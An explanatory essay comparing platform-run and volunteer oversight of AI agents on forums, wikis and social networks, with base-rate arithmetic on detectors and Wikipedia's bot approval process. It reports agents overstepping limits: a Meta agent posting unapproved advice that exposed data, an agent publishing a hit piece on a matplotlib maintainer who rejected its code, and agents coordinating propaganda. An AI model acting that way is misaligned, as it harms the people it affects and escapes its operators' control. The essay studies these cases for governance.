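# Centralised and community oversight of AI agents in public online spaces

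## What does it mean to oversee an AI agent in a public online space?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions, such as posting a message or editing a page, without a person approving each one. Agents now hold accounts on forums, wikis, social networks and code-sharing sites, where they answer questions, submit work and change their behaviour in response to what they read. Overseeing them means making and enforcing rules for that conduct. This can be done by the company or foundation that runs a site or by the people who use it, and most sites combine the two.

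Suppose someone on a programming forum asks how to free up space on a database server. An AI agent replies with a command that also deletes the backups. A second agent, run by someone else, reads the reply and repeats it in another thread, so the advice seems to come from two independent members. A reader runs the command, loses a week's work and complains.

Four parties can oversee the two agents, and each sees a different part of what happens. The operator is the person or organisation that set an agent running and gave it its task. Operators can read the agent's instructions and usually its logs, and they can switch it off, but they may not be watching. The developer is the company or group that trained the model inside the agent. It can change how later versions of the model behave, but it may never learn of the bad answer, because it gets no record of what the model writes if the operator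 has downloaded the model and runs it at home. The host is the organisation that runs the forum's servers and accounts. It can see sign-up details, network addresses and the timing of posts across the whole site, and it can close an account, but it cannot see the agent's instructions. The community is the forum's members, including the volunteers who moderate. They are the most likely to know that the command is wrong. They can say so, delete the answer and bar the account from their part of the site, but they usually cannot find out who is behind it.

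In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta staff had access to company and user data that they were not authorised to see. A Meta spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data, that a footer marked the reply as automated, and that the employee knew it came from a bot. The label therefore did not prevent the incident. The events were fairly easy to reconstruct because Meta ran both the forum and the agent, and the readers were its own staff. The Information, which broke the story, worked from internal messages and an incident report. On a public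 forum, several organisations would hold these records, with no duty to share them.

The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is a first-hand account by a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. The project required a human who understood the changes to vouch for any new code, so the maintainer closed a contribution from an agent account named MJ Rathbun. The agent then wrote and published an article attacking the maintainer's character. The project could refuse the code, but it could not see who ran the agent, and the operator came forward only later. Esteban Ponce de León of the research group DFRLab, quoted in RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026), describes this as a break in the "attribution chain", in which a human sets up the agent, readers assume the agent acted on its own, and the human can disclaim its posts.

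### Six tasks of oversight

Keeping order on a website is usually called moderation. *The Virtues of Moderation* (Grimmelmann, 2015) sorts it into four techniques: excluding people, pricing participation, organising what readers see, and setting norms. These describe what moderators do to members. For agents, it helps to divide the work into six tasks instead, because the party best placed to do one may be unable to do another.

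Oversight starts with making rules about whether agents may post at all, how often, and whether an agent must be declared, meaning that its account says openly that an AI runs it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the policy pages of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025 and found that just over two-thirds had explicit provisions on AI-generated content. The rest relied on their general content rules. But rules about content don't settle what agents may do, since a person can paste in a machine-written paragraph and an agent can post a link to a human-written one.

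The next task is deciding who may enter. In October 2026 X, formerly Twitter, added a "liveness check" to test whether humans run the profiles it suspects (Hutchinson, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, 2026). Someone must also notice breaches, since an account that was entitled to join may still misbehave. X is trying to automate some of this too, with a system that detects and tags posts that AI may have generated (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026). On the programming forum, however, a reader noticed the breach after the damage was done. Then someone has to impose a sanction, which can be a ban, a deletion or something milder. Instagram, for example, demotes AI-generated influencers who don't label their accounts (Bell, *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*, 2026).

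The fifth task is hearing appeals, because the first four produce mistakes. A false positive is a person, or an agent with permission to be there, whom an overseer has wrongly flagged or punished. Volunteers can hear such complaints about their own decisions. The host is above them, and Grimmelmann calls its control over the software "unappealable". If the company that owns the servers has closed an account, there is no one higher within the site to appeal to.

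Grimmelmann's scheme has no good counterpart to the last task, correcting the agent itself. The closest is norm-setting, in which members criticise someone who breaks a custom, and that person may learn to check themselves the next time. A rebuke to an agent has a lasting effect only if the agent stores it in persistent memory (notes it keeps between sessions and rereads), the operator rewrites its instructions, or the developer changes the model. Even if the forum deletes both answers and bans both accounts, the second agent will be just as likely to repeat a stranger's command on another site.

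### The range from centralised to community oversight

Centralised oversight means that the host makes and enforces rules for the whole site. Community oversight means that participants, usually unpaid, make and enforce rules for the space they share. Almost all sites fall somewhere between the two. The owner of the servers is not always the one who moderates. Grimmelmann's example is Wikipedia, where one foundation owns the infrastructure and a scattered body of editors moderates.

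Caplan, in *Content or Context Moderation?*, interviewed staff or representatives of ten major platforms and found three approaches to moderation. In artisanal moderation, as at Vimeo or Patreon, a small in-house team decides cases by hand. Industrial moderation, as at Facebook or Google, separates the people who write policy from the large workforce and the software that apply it. Community-reliant moderation, as at Reddit and Wikimedia, has a small policy team at the top and many volunteers below. Caplan argues that each approach makes a different trade-off between judging a post in context and treating like cases alike across a huge site. The artisanal type is centralised but small, so the overseer can also know the community well. For example, the owner of a small forum who reads every thread has the host's powers and much of the community's knowledge.

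*Decentralizing Platform Power* (Jhaver, Frey and Zhang, 2021) offers the more useful scheme for placing particular sites, drawing on political science on federal states. It distinguishes a top level (the platform), a bottom level (users) and the middle levels between, such as a subreddit, one of Reddit's self-managed communities. It then compares how far the levels' responsibilities overlap, how independent each middle unit is, who can sanction whom, who supports whom, and whether a user can belong to several units at once. The table uses these comparisons to order five sites from most to least centralised.

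| Site | Who governs from day to day | What the top level can still do |
|---|---|---|
| X | The company | Nearly everything; shared blocklists once gave users a weak layer of their own |
| Facebook | The company in the news feed, volunteer administrators in Groups | Remove posts anywhere, Groups included |
| Reddit | Volunteer moderators in each subreddit | Ban or quarantine a whole subreddit |
| Wikipedia | Editors of each language edition, who can also strip administrators of their powers | Run the servers and support the editions, within bylaws that limit interference |
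| A Mastodon server | Whoever runs that server | Develop the shared software; no central office can ban a server |

Facebook combines community and centralised moderation. Seering (2020), in *Reconsidering Community Self-Moderation*, lists Facebook Groups with Wikipedia and Reddit as community-based, while Caplan classifies Facebook's moderation as industrial. Both are right, since an agent that posts in a hobby group is subject to the group's volunteer moderators and to Meta's site-wide rules. *Policy Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), notes more generally that community-reliant and industrial methods are not mutually exclusive in practice.

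The value of a community's freedom to moderate itself depends on whether the platform can take that freedom back. Reddit's moderators make the vast majority of decisions about their subreddits without much supervision, but when some of them staged a protest, the chief executive, Steve Huffman, pushed through changes to combat it. Jhaver and colleagues found little evidence that platforms evaluate how their communities moderate, except in the most public or egregious cases. A subreddit that let AI agents act unchecked could probably continue doing so for some time before anyone at the company looked.

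Mastodon is harder to place than the table suggests. It is free software that lets anyone set up a small social network, called a server, that exchanges posts with others like it. No one governs the whole network. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* that one server has no say over what another allows, and its main remedy is to block the other server entirely. Within a single server, though, the administrator owns the machine, writes the rules and enforces them. Oversight there is centralised on a very small scale, and a member who dislikes it may have little recourse except to leave.

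Agent-only networks such as Moltbook are hard to place in this range, because the label describes the members and leaves open who governs them. The forum 1F916 is an extreme example. According to its front page, quoted by the writer Howard Rheingold (2026), it has no login, accounts or human identity check. Only a key distinguishes one participant from another, and humans may post by hand. This leaves almost no means of carrying out two of the six tasks, entry and sanctions. Somebody still runs the server, though. In *No Mods, No Masters*, Grimmelmann and Sobel call the idea that fixed code can free an online space from human control a mirage, and a forum without entry controls seems a fair test of their view.

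### How agents differ from spam bots and from people

Sites have fought automated accounts for decades, but their defences suit the older kind. Grimmelmann treats spam as overuse that clogs servers and buries what readers came for. Software handles overuse well because automatic rules work best on hard figures, such as the number of messages an account has sent. An agent need not trigger such rules. It can write fluent text that fits the thread, and its operator can have it post four times a day and pause at night. The bad advice about the database, for example, came in a single polite, on-topic message.

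Agents also lack much of what makes people governable. The chief use of identity in a community, on Grimmelmann's account, is that it lets others connect past behaviour with a present member. Someone who has given sound answers for five years will probably give another tomorrow. An agent's account can build up the same record, but the operator can swap the model or rewrite the instructions overnight, and the record then describes a program that is no longer running. (The same quality has a good side. An operator who accepts a complaint can mend the agent that evening, which nobody can do with a stubborn human.)

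Bans are also less effective against agents, for a related reason. A ban deters members who have put enough into their standing to mind losing it, and moderators often cannot tell a newcomer from an old offender using a new name. A person who returns after a ban has to build up a new account by hand, but an operator can copy an agent in minutes and run fifty of them. This makes it easy to mount a Sybil attack, in which one actor runs many accounts to look like many participants. The copies may not need a person to direct them. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a modelled network in which, according to the scientist Luca Luceri, even simple agents could coordinate and amplify one another without human control. The result may not carry over to a live site, but if it does, there may be nobody directing the agents for an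 overseer to find.

### Three tests

Any arrangement for overseeing agents must be judged by three tests. The simplest is effectiveness, which depends on how much harm from agents the arrangement prevents, how many false positives it produces and how much labour it requires. It can't be expected to prevent all harm. Grimmelmann thinks moderation probably cannot stop all abuse without destroying the community it protects, and should aim to keep abuse within bounds without imposing too great a burden.

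An arrangement is legitimate if those subject to its rules have good reason to accept the authority of whoever made them. An effective arrangement can lack legitimacy. Grimmelmann says that openness about decisions tends to win support for them, but spammers can learn to pass a filter whose workings are public. A host that keeps its agent detector secret for that reason may catch more agents, but will find it harder to explain its decision to a person it has locked out by mistake.

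The third test is how a system fails, because two systems with the same average record can fail in very different ways. A central checkpoint stops a spammer everywhere at once, but a spammer who gets past it can bother everyone. Dividing the work among communities gives more lines of defence, but Jhaver and colleagues warn that it can also bring more points of failure and more overhead. On the programming forum, a host whose filter passed the first agent's answer would very likely have passed the second agent's copy too. Volunteers might have caught the command in one thread but missed it in the other because nobody was awake.

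## How well can a platform oversee AI agents from the top?

The records that only a host can see are mostly about how an account connects and behaves. From them, a host might learn that two agents on a programming forum signed up from the same network, but not that their advice is wrong.

### From signal to sanction

Hosts rarely reveal how their detectors work, but in 2021 a fault at Reddit briefly showed a volunteer moderator the site's internal reasons for removing spam. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) reproduces one of these messages. It concerns a comment from an account less than two hours old, with a negative reputation score and four reports from other users. It also lists a spam score of 0.73, the user's internet provider, email service, browser and language settings, and what appears to be a fingerprint of the encrypted connection. Programs set up such connections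 in slightly different ways, so a fingerprint can expose a script that poses as an ordinary browser. Moderators can see the reports but not the technical details. For such removals, lyra's app normally showed only the word "Auto" as the reason.

Reddit has probably changed its system a lot since then, but every connection still produces signals of this kind. They are most useful when the host compares accounts. Suppose an operator runs fifty agents on the programming forum, each posting four times a day and writing nothing odd. If all fifty accounts signed up in one afternoon, connect through the same rented server and upvote one another within minutes, the host can link them without reading their posts. The same comparison finds nothing when one person runs one agent on a home laptop, because the agent shares its owner's address and browser. A single agent can still do harm, as MJ Rathbun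 did when it attacked the matplotlib maintainer.

Software then combines the signals into a score. Social Media Today reports that Reddit checks signals as soon as someone creates an account, and uses language models to catch coordinated behaviour that its older systems missed. The host's response depends on the score and on how much the host minds making a mistake. It can slow an account down, ask for proof that a human is present, or remove the account. A shadowban, mentioned in one of lyra's screenshots, lets an account keep posting but hides its posts from everyone else.

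Milder measures suit a platform that doubts its own detector. In their study of 40 platforms, Gao and colleagues found that Medium and Yelp rely more on demoting AI-generated text in recommendations than on finding and removing all of it. They interpret this as a practical response to the unreliability of text detection. A mistaken demotion does less damage than a mistaken ban, but it is also harder for the affected user to notice and therefore to appeal.

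Platforms say little about human review or appeals, which should correct the software's errors. Of the platforms that explain how they distinguish AI-generated content, only Medium told users that people check what the software flags. Only Reddit and X mentioned appeals when discussing AI-generated content that breaks their general rules, and only Pinterest and Vimeo offered a way to contest a mistaken AI label. TikTok tells users that they cannot remove an automatic label.

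### Why an accurate detector accuses so many people

Suppose a site has 100 million accounts, of which agents run 1 million and people run 99 million. If its detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people, it will flag 950,000 agents and 990,000 people. Only 49% of the flagged accounts would belong to agents, so if the site banned every flagged account, it would ban more people than agents.

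The detector isn't bad. It produces this result because people so greatly outnumber agents. If *p* is the share of accounts that agents run, *s* the share of agents that the detector catches, and *f* the share of people it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged accounts that really belong to agents is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table keeps the same detector and the same 100 million accounts, and changes only *p*.

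| Accounts run by agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | Agents as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95,000 | 999,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 950,000 | 990,000 | 49% |
| 5% | 4,750,000 | 950,000 | 83% |
| 20% | 19,000,000 | 800,000 | 96% |

It is hard to know which row describes a real site. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, puts AI-generated content at around 5% on Reddit and Wikipedia, and perhaps as much as 40% on LinkedIn. But those are shares of content. A person who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph adds to them without being an agent, while one agent can write thousands of posts from a single account. Whichever row applies, the host and its users will care about different columns. From the top row to the bottom, the detector goes from nearly useless to 96% right, but the number of people it wrongly accuses falls only from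 999,000 to 800,000.

A second check can remove most of the false positives. If the host runs another equally accurate test on only the flagged accounts, and the two tests' errors are independent, the second test flags 902,500 of the 950,000 agents and only 9,900 of the 990,000 people. Agents then make up 99% of the accounts that fail both tests, but the host misses 97,500 agents instead of 50,000.

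The two checks may not be independent, however, because writing that looks mechanical to software may well look mechanical to staff too. Gilbert, who moderates the subreddit r/AskHistorians, reports that the people whom other users falsely accuse of using AI are often learning English or have disabilities. Gao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mink and others in which the demographic identity shown on fake LinkedIn profiles biased reviewers. If the second check still catches 95% of the agents but clears only half of the wrongly flagged people, 495,000 people remain wrongly flagged and agents make up only 65% of the flagged accounts.

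The second check should therefore ideally use a different kind of evidence. If the first test examined writing style, the second could examine connections between accounts, or ask for proof that a human runs the account, as Reddit does with accounts it suspects. An operator can still pass that test and then hand the account back to the agent. Having staff read the cases is slow but feasible. At five minutes each, the 1.94 million flagged accounts would take about 160,000 hours, or roughly 90 people working for a year. Meta could afford that, but a small forum with the same error rates would have to find volunteers to review its flagged accounts.

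Hosts also scan their accounts repeatedly. If the detector ran once a month and its errors were independent each time, it would wrongly flag about 11% of all people at least once in a year. If it repeated the same errors, it would wrongly flag the same 990,000 people every month, which may be worse.

### Rules on paper and rules in force

Gao and colleagues studied the written rules of 40 platforms, scraping 2,518 web pages and keeping 361 that dealt with AI-generated content. Twenty-five platforms said their existing rules, such as those on spam and impersonation, also cover AI-generated content, and 18 had some way to disclose or label it. Only five restricted it further. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned it from everything except users' own profiles, and Yelp banned it from reviews.

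The study's findings are less reassuring for agents that write text. Nine platforms said they look for digital signatures, such as the watermarks and hidden data that image, audio and video generators attach to their output. An agent's written reply usually has no such signature. Five described classifiers, programs that estimate from the content itself whether AI made it, but Gao and colleagues consider these unreliable for text in particular. The rules also place responsibility on the user who creates and shares the content. That works when a person decides to post, but it offers little guidance when an agent makes the decision and its operator only finds out later.

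Reading a platform's bot policy isn't enough to tell whether the platform enforces it. Radivojevic and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Bot Policies*, tested enforcement on eight platforms: X, Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Reddit, LinkedIn and Mastodon. They built a bot that controlled an ordinary web browser and used AI models to produce its posts, and it managed to publish a harmless test message on all eight. Meta's sites were the hardest to post on and suspended several of the team's accounts before an attempt worked, while Reddit, X and Mastodon presented almost no difficulty.

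That result is now dated, because X and Reddit have both introduced checks on accounts they suspect of automation. The test was also easy for the agent, since a single harmless post gives a detector little to work with and a platform may reasonably leave it alone. Still, it showed that a platform could ban undeclared bots for years with almost no enforcement at the point of entry.

Reddit's figures from June and July 2026 are more recent, but each measures something narrower than it seems to. The company says that it blocks up to 23 million "spam views" a day. PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026) explains that these are views that users would have had if the software had not intercepted the content first. The figure is therefore an estimate. According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, the systems catch roughly 25,000 posts and comments a day. If both figures cover the same material,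 Reddit is assuming that each item would have had about 920 views.

Reddit also revokes nearly two million votes cast by inauthentic accounts each day. Some of those votes may have moved a post up the page before Reddit revoked them. In April the company said it removes 100,000 automated accounts a day, but most of these may be crude scripts.

News outlets disagree about two of the other figures. Engadget reports that users' exposure to spam fell 20% in January to March 2026 compared with the previous three months, whereas Social Media Today calls this a year-on-year fall. Engadget also reports a drop of more than 40% in exposure to harmful content, but Social Media Today reports the 40% as a drop in false positives. The second disagreement matters more, because a 40% cut in false positives would be the only published evidence here on how often Reddit makes false accusations. Engadget gives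 the exact months and links the 40% to faster enforcement, so its version is safer to rely on.

MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit cut enforcement time for hateful and violent English text from hours to under five seconds, measured from when the system detects the post. The system would never detect the polite, wrong advice about the database, so the figure doesn't cover posts like that.

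None of these numbers counts agents, and none includes the agents that Reddit missed. An earlier Facebook figure also left out what the platform missed. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it, as *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) recalls. That paper is from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online. Because the figure was a share of what Facebook removed, it could have been 99% even if Facebook had missed most of the content it was looking for.

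Digg, a link-sharing site, relaunched with measures against bots, but they proved insufficient. Discourse's *The Digg Lesson* (2026) attributes the failure to the decision to let users run their own communities at the public launch, before Digg had settled rules or experienced moderators. Discourse sells forum software, so it has an interest in concluding that moderation tools matter. Still, the case counts against the idea that a host can filter out bots first and leave communities to handle the rest.

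### Where banned users go

An agent that a host does detect may go elsewhere. Research on people gives some reason to think site-wide bans work anyway. In 2015 Reddit closed two hateful subreddits, r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) analysed more than 100 million posts and comments in *You Can't Stay Here*. More members of the two subreddits than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech, measured by lists of terms typical of the two groups, and the subreddits they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

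This leaves open what happened to the people who left. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed two other communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, from Reddit to websites of their own. The moves left both communities with fewer posts, active users and newcomers. However, the people who moved from r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation on their new site, so Reddit's ban may have made them more extreme.

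How much of this applies to agents depends on why people behaved as they did. Some of Reddit's users presumably left because starting again was a nuisance, and others adapted because they wanted to stay in good standing. Neither reason applies well to agents, but losing an audience should hurt their operators too. Someone who runs agents to recommend a product on Reddit gains little by moving them to a forum with few readers. Site-wide bans should therefore work best against agents that need a large audience, and much less well against an agent like the one that offered code to matplotlib, which needed only one project and one maintainer.

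Both studies also examined the closure of whole communities, where the host knew exactly what it was closing. Undeclared agents are scattered among people, so how well a ban on them works depends on how accurately the platform can detect them.

### Four ways to fail

Meta's recent account bans include examples of mistakes at this scale. In March 2026 the company said it would let AI decide more cases about which accounts break its rules, and handle the appeals. It later laid off thousands of staff, including some who did that work. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband on Facebook and Instagram, with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the accounts for fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Athenia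 Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only when *The New York Times* intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

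Meta disputes that AI is to blame. Its spokesman said that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper raised. If older tools did ban them, these cases are poor evidence against the new system. But a 13% reduction could still leave many mistakes, because Meta did not say how many its staff made. In the base-rate example, it would leave about 861,000 people wrongly flagged. The complaint about appeals also applies whichever tool imposed the ban. If the same kind of software reviews the appeal, it may repeat the original error for the same reason, because its mistakes may not be independent of the first tool's.

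Meta's grounds in these cases were fraud and child exploitation, and nobody accused Hanson or Rodney of being a bot. A ban for being an agent could be even harder to contest, because a person accused of fraud can produce receipts, while a person accused of being an agent has no equally obvious way to show that they wrote their own posts.

Site-wide software can also work against a community's aims by promoting behaviour that its volunteers then have to clean up. Reddit ranks posts higher if they collect votes early. r/AskHistorians requires long, careful answers, which take time to write, so Gilbert and the other moderators remove jokes, links and quick replies to leave room for them. An agent can write something long and plausible in seconds, so it collects early votes while a historian is still researching an answer. When Reddit removes something from a subreddit without giving a reason,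 the volunteers can't easily tell whether the software has broken up a spam ring or misjudged one of their regulars.

Reddit uses a central tool to enforce communities' local rules. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) describes Rules Hub, which uses the company's AI to judge whether a post violates the intent of a subreddit's own rules. Moderators choose whether the tool flags the post for them or removes it automatically. Reddit tested the optional tool in over 700 communities before planning a wider release. Rules Hub should save moderators work, but it also lets Reddit decide, through its AI, what a community meant by its rules, at least where moderators have chosen automatic removal and stopped checking the results.

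Central rules are hard to fit to different contexts. Only nine of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues studied defined AI-generated content, and their definitions differed. TikTok includes images, video and audio with any degree of AI modification, while Pixiv, a site for artists, includes only work in which AI did all or most of the production. Either definition would be awkward on a site with thousands of communities, because a rule strict enough for r/AskHistorians would be too strict for a group where people test their own bots.

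Rules based on how a post looks can do serious harm when the post's value lies in its purpose. EFF points to the automated removal of extremist videos, some of which documented human rights abuses. Human Rights Watch warned in a 2020 report, which EFF quotes, that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes is disappearing this way. Similarly, if an agent posted known scam messages so that others could recognise them, a filter that looked only at the text would remove it along with the scammers.

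The last weakness is that the host has money at stake. In the third quarter of 2026, Reddit earned $847 million of its $895 million in revenue from advertising, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). It also licenses its users' posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year. Reddit has reason to fight bots because advertisers and AI companies are paying for human opinion, but it has less reason to find out exactly how many it has missed. Checking every account would put off some new members and might reveal more bots than advertisers would like. PPC Land notes that Reddit's figures on blocked spam are also part of its sales pitch to brands.

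Reddit's efforts to stop manipulation don't seem to have made it expensive. Novaknown found upvotes on sale for two cents each, and estimates that about 40 cents' worth can lift a planted post's score into the range that chatbots quote. At that price, replacing all the votes Reddit revokes in a day would cost around $40,000.

Many hosts also have their own AI products. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, observes that social media companies encourage people to use AI even as they try to limit the flood of AI content. Gao and colleagues found that 17 of the 40 platforms offered their users AI tools, and that Quora, a question-and-answer site, posted AI-generated answers to some of its users' questions. Such a host writes the rules for both its own agents and other people's. It might do so fairly, but outsiders would find that hard to check.

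### What only the centre can offer

The first argument for central oversight is the volume of work. In the second half of 2025, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, received about 22 million reports of rule violations and took 6.9 million enforcement actions against 4.5 million accounts, or around 37,000 actions a day. Snap reports that its median time from detection to final action in the United States over the same period was one minute for harassment, under a minute for spam and impersonation, and eight minutes for posts about suicide and self-harm. Volunteers cannot match this because they have jobs and need sleep, while agents can post all night. The medians cover only what Snap detected, and a fast decision may still be wrong, but far fewer people will see a scam link if it is removed within a minute instead of the next morning.

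Central rules are also more consistent, which helps operators of honest agents. An operator can program an agent to obey one limit on how often it posts, but obeying the separate customs of several thousand subreddits is much harder, and a well-meaning operator will get some of them wrong. A central system also applies its bad decisions consistently, and EFF quotes a 2025 declaration by human rights experts from the United Nations and regional bodies warning that AI moderation can amplify existing inequalities. But a central error leaves a pattern that an auditor with access to the host's records could find and measure, which would not be true if ten thousand volunteers each misjudged foreigners in their own way.

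The strongest argument for oversight by the platform is that only the platform can see activity across communities. In early 2023, a group of bots using ChatGPT attacked r/AskHistorians and several other subreddits at once. To the moderators of any one subreddit, the bots would have looked like a few unusually fluent new users. Reddit could compare the accounts, but at the time that was not enough. A moderator told Vice, in *Reddit Moderators Brace for a ChatGPT Spam Apocalypse*, that most removals were manual because the site's automated systems struggled with AI-written content. Reddit now uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour, which is meant to address this problem. The company's spam figures suggest some progress, but they don't count agents separately.

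Part of a platform's advantage over volunteer moderators comes from its own design choices. Reddit introduced a setting that lets users hide their posting history from others, and by August 2025 moderators had noticed bot farms using it. Reddit's detectors can still read a hidden history, but a volunteer checking whether a suspicious newcomer has posted the same praise of a product in thirty other subreddits may now find an empty profile.

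## How well can a volunteer community oversee AI agents?

Volunteers cannot see network addresses or sign-up records, but they know their subject and read others' posts closely. On most forums and wikis, they write their own rules, watch new contributions, warn people who break the rules and block those who continue. They discuss hard cases in public and can look up those discussions when similar cases arise.

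Wikipedia does nearly all of its oversight in the open. Its software keeps every version of every article, and any editor can undo another's change. Volunteers called patrollers check new articles. An editor who notices a problem normally starts by leaving a message on the other account's public talk page. If that doesn't help, the editor can report the account on a noticeboard, and an administrator (an experienced editor with extra powers) can block it. Larger questions, such as what to do about AI agents, go to a discussion page called the Village Pump. In Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), a Wikimedia Foundation spokesperson explains that volunteer editors, not the foundation, set editorial policy.

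### When people can govern what they share

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage resources that overuse can ruin, such as fishing grounds, pastures and irrigation canals. Many economists had assumed that users would exhaust such a resource unless a government or a private owner took control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities that had looked after these resources for generations with communities that had failed to do so, and identified eight features that the successful ones tended to share.

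A wiki can run out of volunteers' time, because somebody has to check each contribution, and an agent can write in a minute what may take a patroller half an hour to verify. Reading doesn't use up the articles themselves, so the table applies Ostrom's features to the volunteers' shared time.

| Ostrom's feature | Wikipedia's version | How AI agents strain it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Anyone may edit, but bots need permission | An agent can pass as a person |
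| Rules that suit local conditions | Each language edition writes its own | An agent may follow the wrong edition's rules |
| Users help to make the rules | Open discussions | Many operators are not editors and take no part |
| Users, or people answerable to them, keep watch | Patrollers and public edit histories | Agents write faster than patrollers can read |
| Penalties start small and grow | A message, a warning, a short block, an indefinite block | A warning works only if the agent or its operator acts on it |
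| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Talk pages and noticeboards | An agent can argue all night, but volunteers cannot |
| Outside authorities respect self-government | The foundation leaves editorial rules to volunteers | Little changes |
| Large systems have several layers | Topic groups, language editions, rules for all editions | A blocked agent can move to another edition or site |

Ostrom's villagers also expected to live beside one another for years, so anyone who took too much water would have to face the neighbours. An agent's operator may be new to the site and have no plans to return, so warnings and bans are weak deterrents. Volunteers should therefore be most effective at overseeing agents whose operators belong to the community and have a reputation there to lose.

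### What posted rules can do

The easiest thing a community can do is state its rules where people will see them. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2019) summarises an experiment testing whether this works on r/science, a subreddit that then had 13.5 million subscribers. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions. In some of them, chosen at random, a notice at the top listed what moderators would remove, such as jokes, abuse and medical advice. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the experiment ran from 25 August to 23 September 2016, and the notice also told readers that the subreddit had 1,200 moderators.

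Without the notice, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules, judged by whether moderators let the comment stand. The notice raised that by 8.4 percentage points, to about 61%. It also increased newcomers' participation by 70% on average, so clear rules don't seem to have deterred them.

The two effects change moderators' workload in opposite directions. Suppose that without the notice, 100 newcomers would each write one comment and moderators would remove about 48 of the comments. With the notice, 170 newcomers would comment and moderators would remove about 66. The community would get nearly twice as many acceptable comments, but moderators would have more to remove.

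*Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven other messages on 4,081 people using an imitation social media feed, and none significantly changed how much they engaged with harmful posts. Some messages described what other users do or approve of, and others appealed to empathy or reputation. Participants saw the message once, on entering the feed, and there were no moderators to enforce it. On r/science, the notice appeared above the discussion, and moderators removed comments that broke the rules. That may explain why the r/science notice had more effect, though the two studies also measured different behaviour.

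Neither study included AI agents. An agent that reads a thread before replying will also read the notice, and that may be enough to get it to follow the rules if its operator has told it to respect local rules. But part of the effect on r/science came from changing who chose to join in, and an agent whose operator has told it to post doesn't make that choice.

Most subreddits have no written rule about AI for an agent to read. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules of 227,737 English-language subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. The share with a rule about AI rose from 0.6% to 1.2% overall, and from 8.4% to 17.1% among the largest 1% of subreddits. Small communities often have no written rules at all, and many have probably never had a problem with AI.

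Lloyd and colleagues also classified 4,458 rules about AI. Some 55% were outright bans, 24% were bans with conditions or exceptions, and 18% required people to disclose that they had used AI. Nearly half concerned images. Art and celebrity subreddits made up about a third of the communities with AI rules, but only 6% of the communities that had rules but none about AI. The researchers suggest that many communities find a ban easier to write than a policy that allows some uses. But a ban is harder to enforce, and it may give operators a reason to hide agents that they would have disclosed under a disclosure rule.

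These rules are mostly about content. Lloyd and colleagues excluded rules that ban bots without mentioning AI, such as one on r/MealPrepSunday that bans every bot unless it provides exceptional value. An old rule of that kind could cover an AI agent, so the share of communities ready for agents may be higher than 1.2%.

### How Wikipedia approves a bot

Wikipedia had rules for automated editors long before language models could write an article. Its bot policy defines bots as programs that need no further human decisions once launched, which fits an AI agent as well as it fits a script that repairs links.

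A bot's operator should be an editor in good standing with experience of the work the bot will do. The operator first creates a separate account for the bot, usually with "Bot" in its name, and identifies their own account on its user page. They then file a public request that sets out exactly what the bot will do, how often it will run, and what evidence there is that the community wants the task done.

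Any editor may comment on the request, but the Bot Approvals Group makes the decision. Its members are editors with technical skills whom the community has approved. A member of the group normally allows a short trial, during which the operator checks the bot's edits and fixes its mistakes. If problems appear, the group can extend the trial. Once the group approves the task, a bureaucrat (an editor who can grant special rights) gives the account a "bot" flag. The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the standard list of recent changes, so that patrollers can concentrate on other edits.

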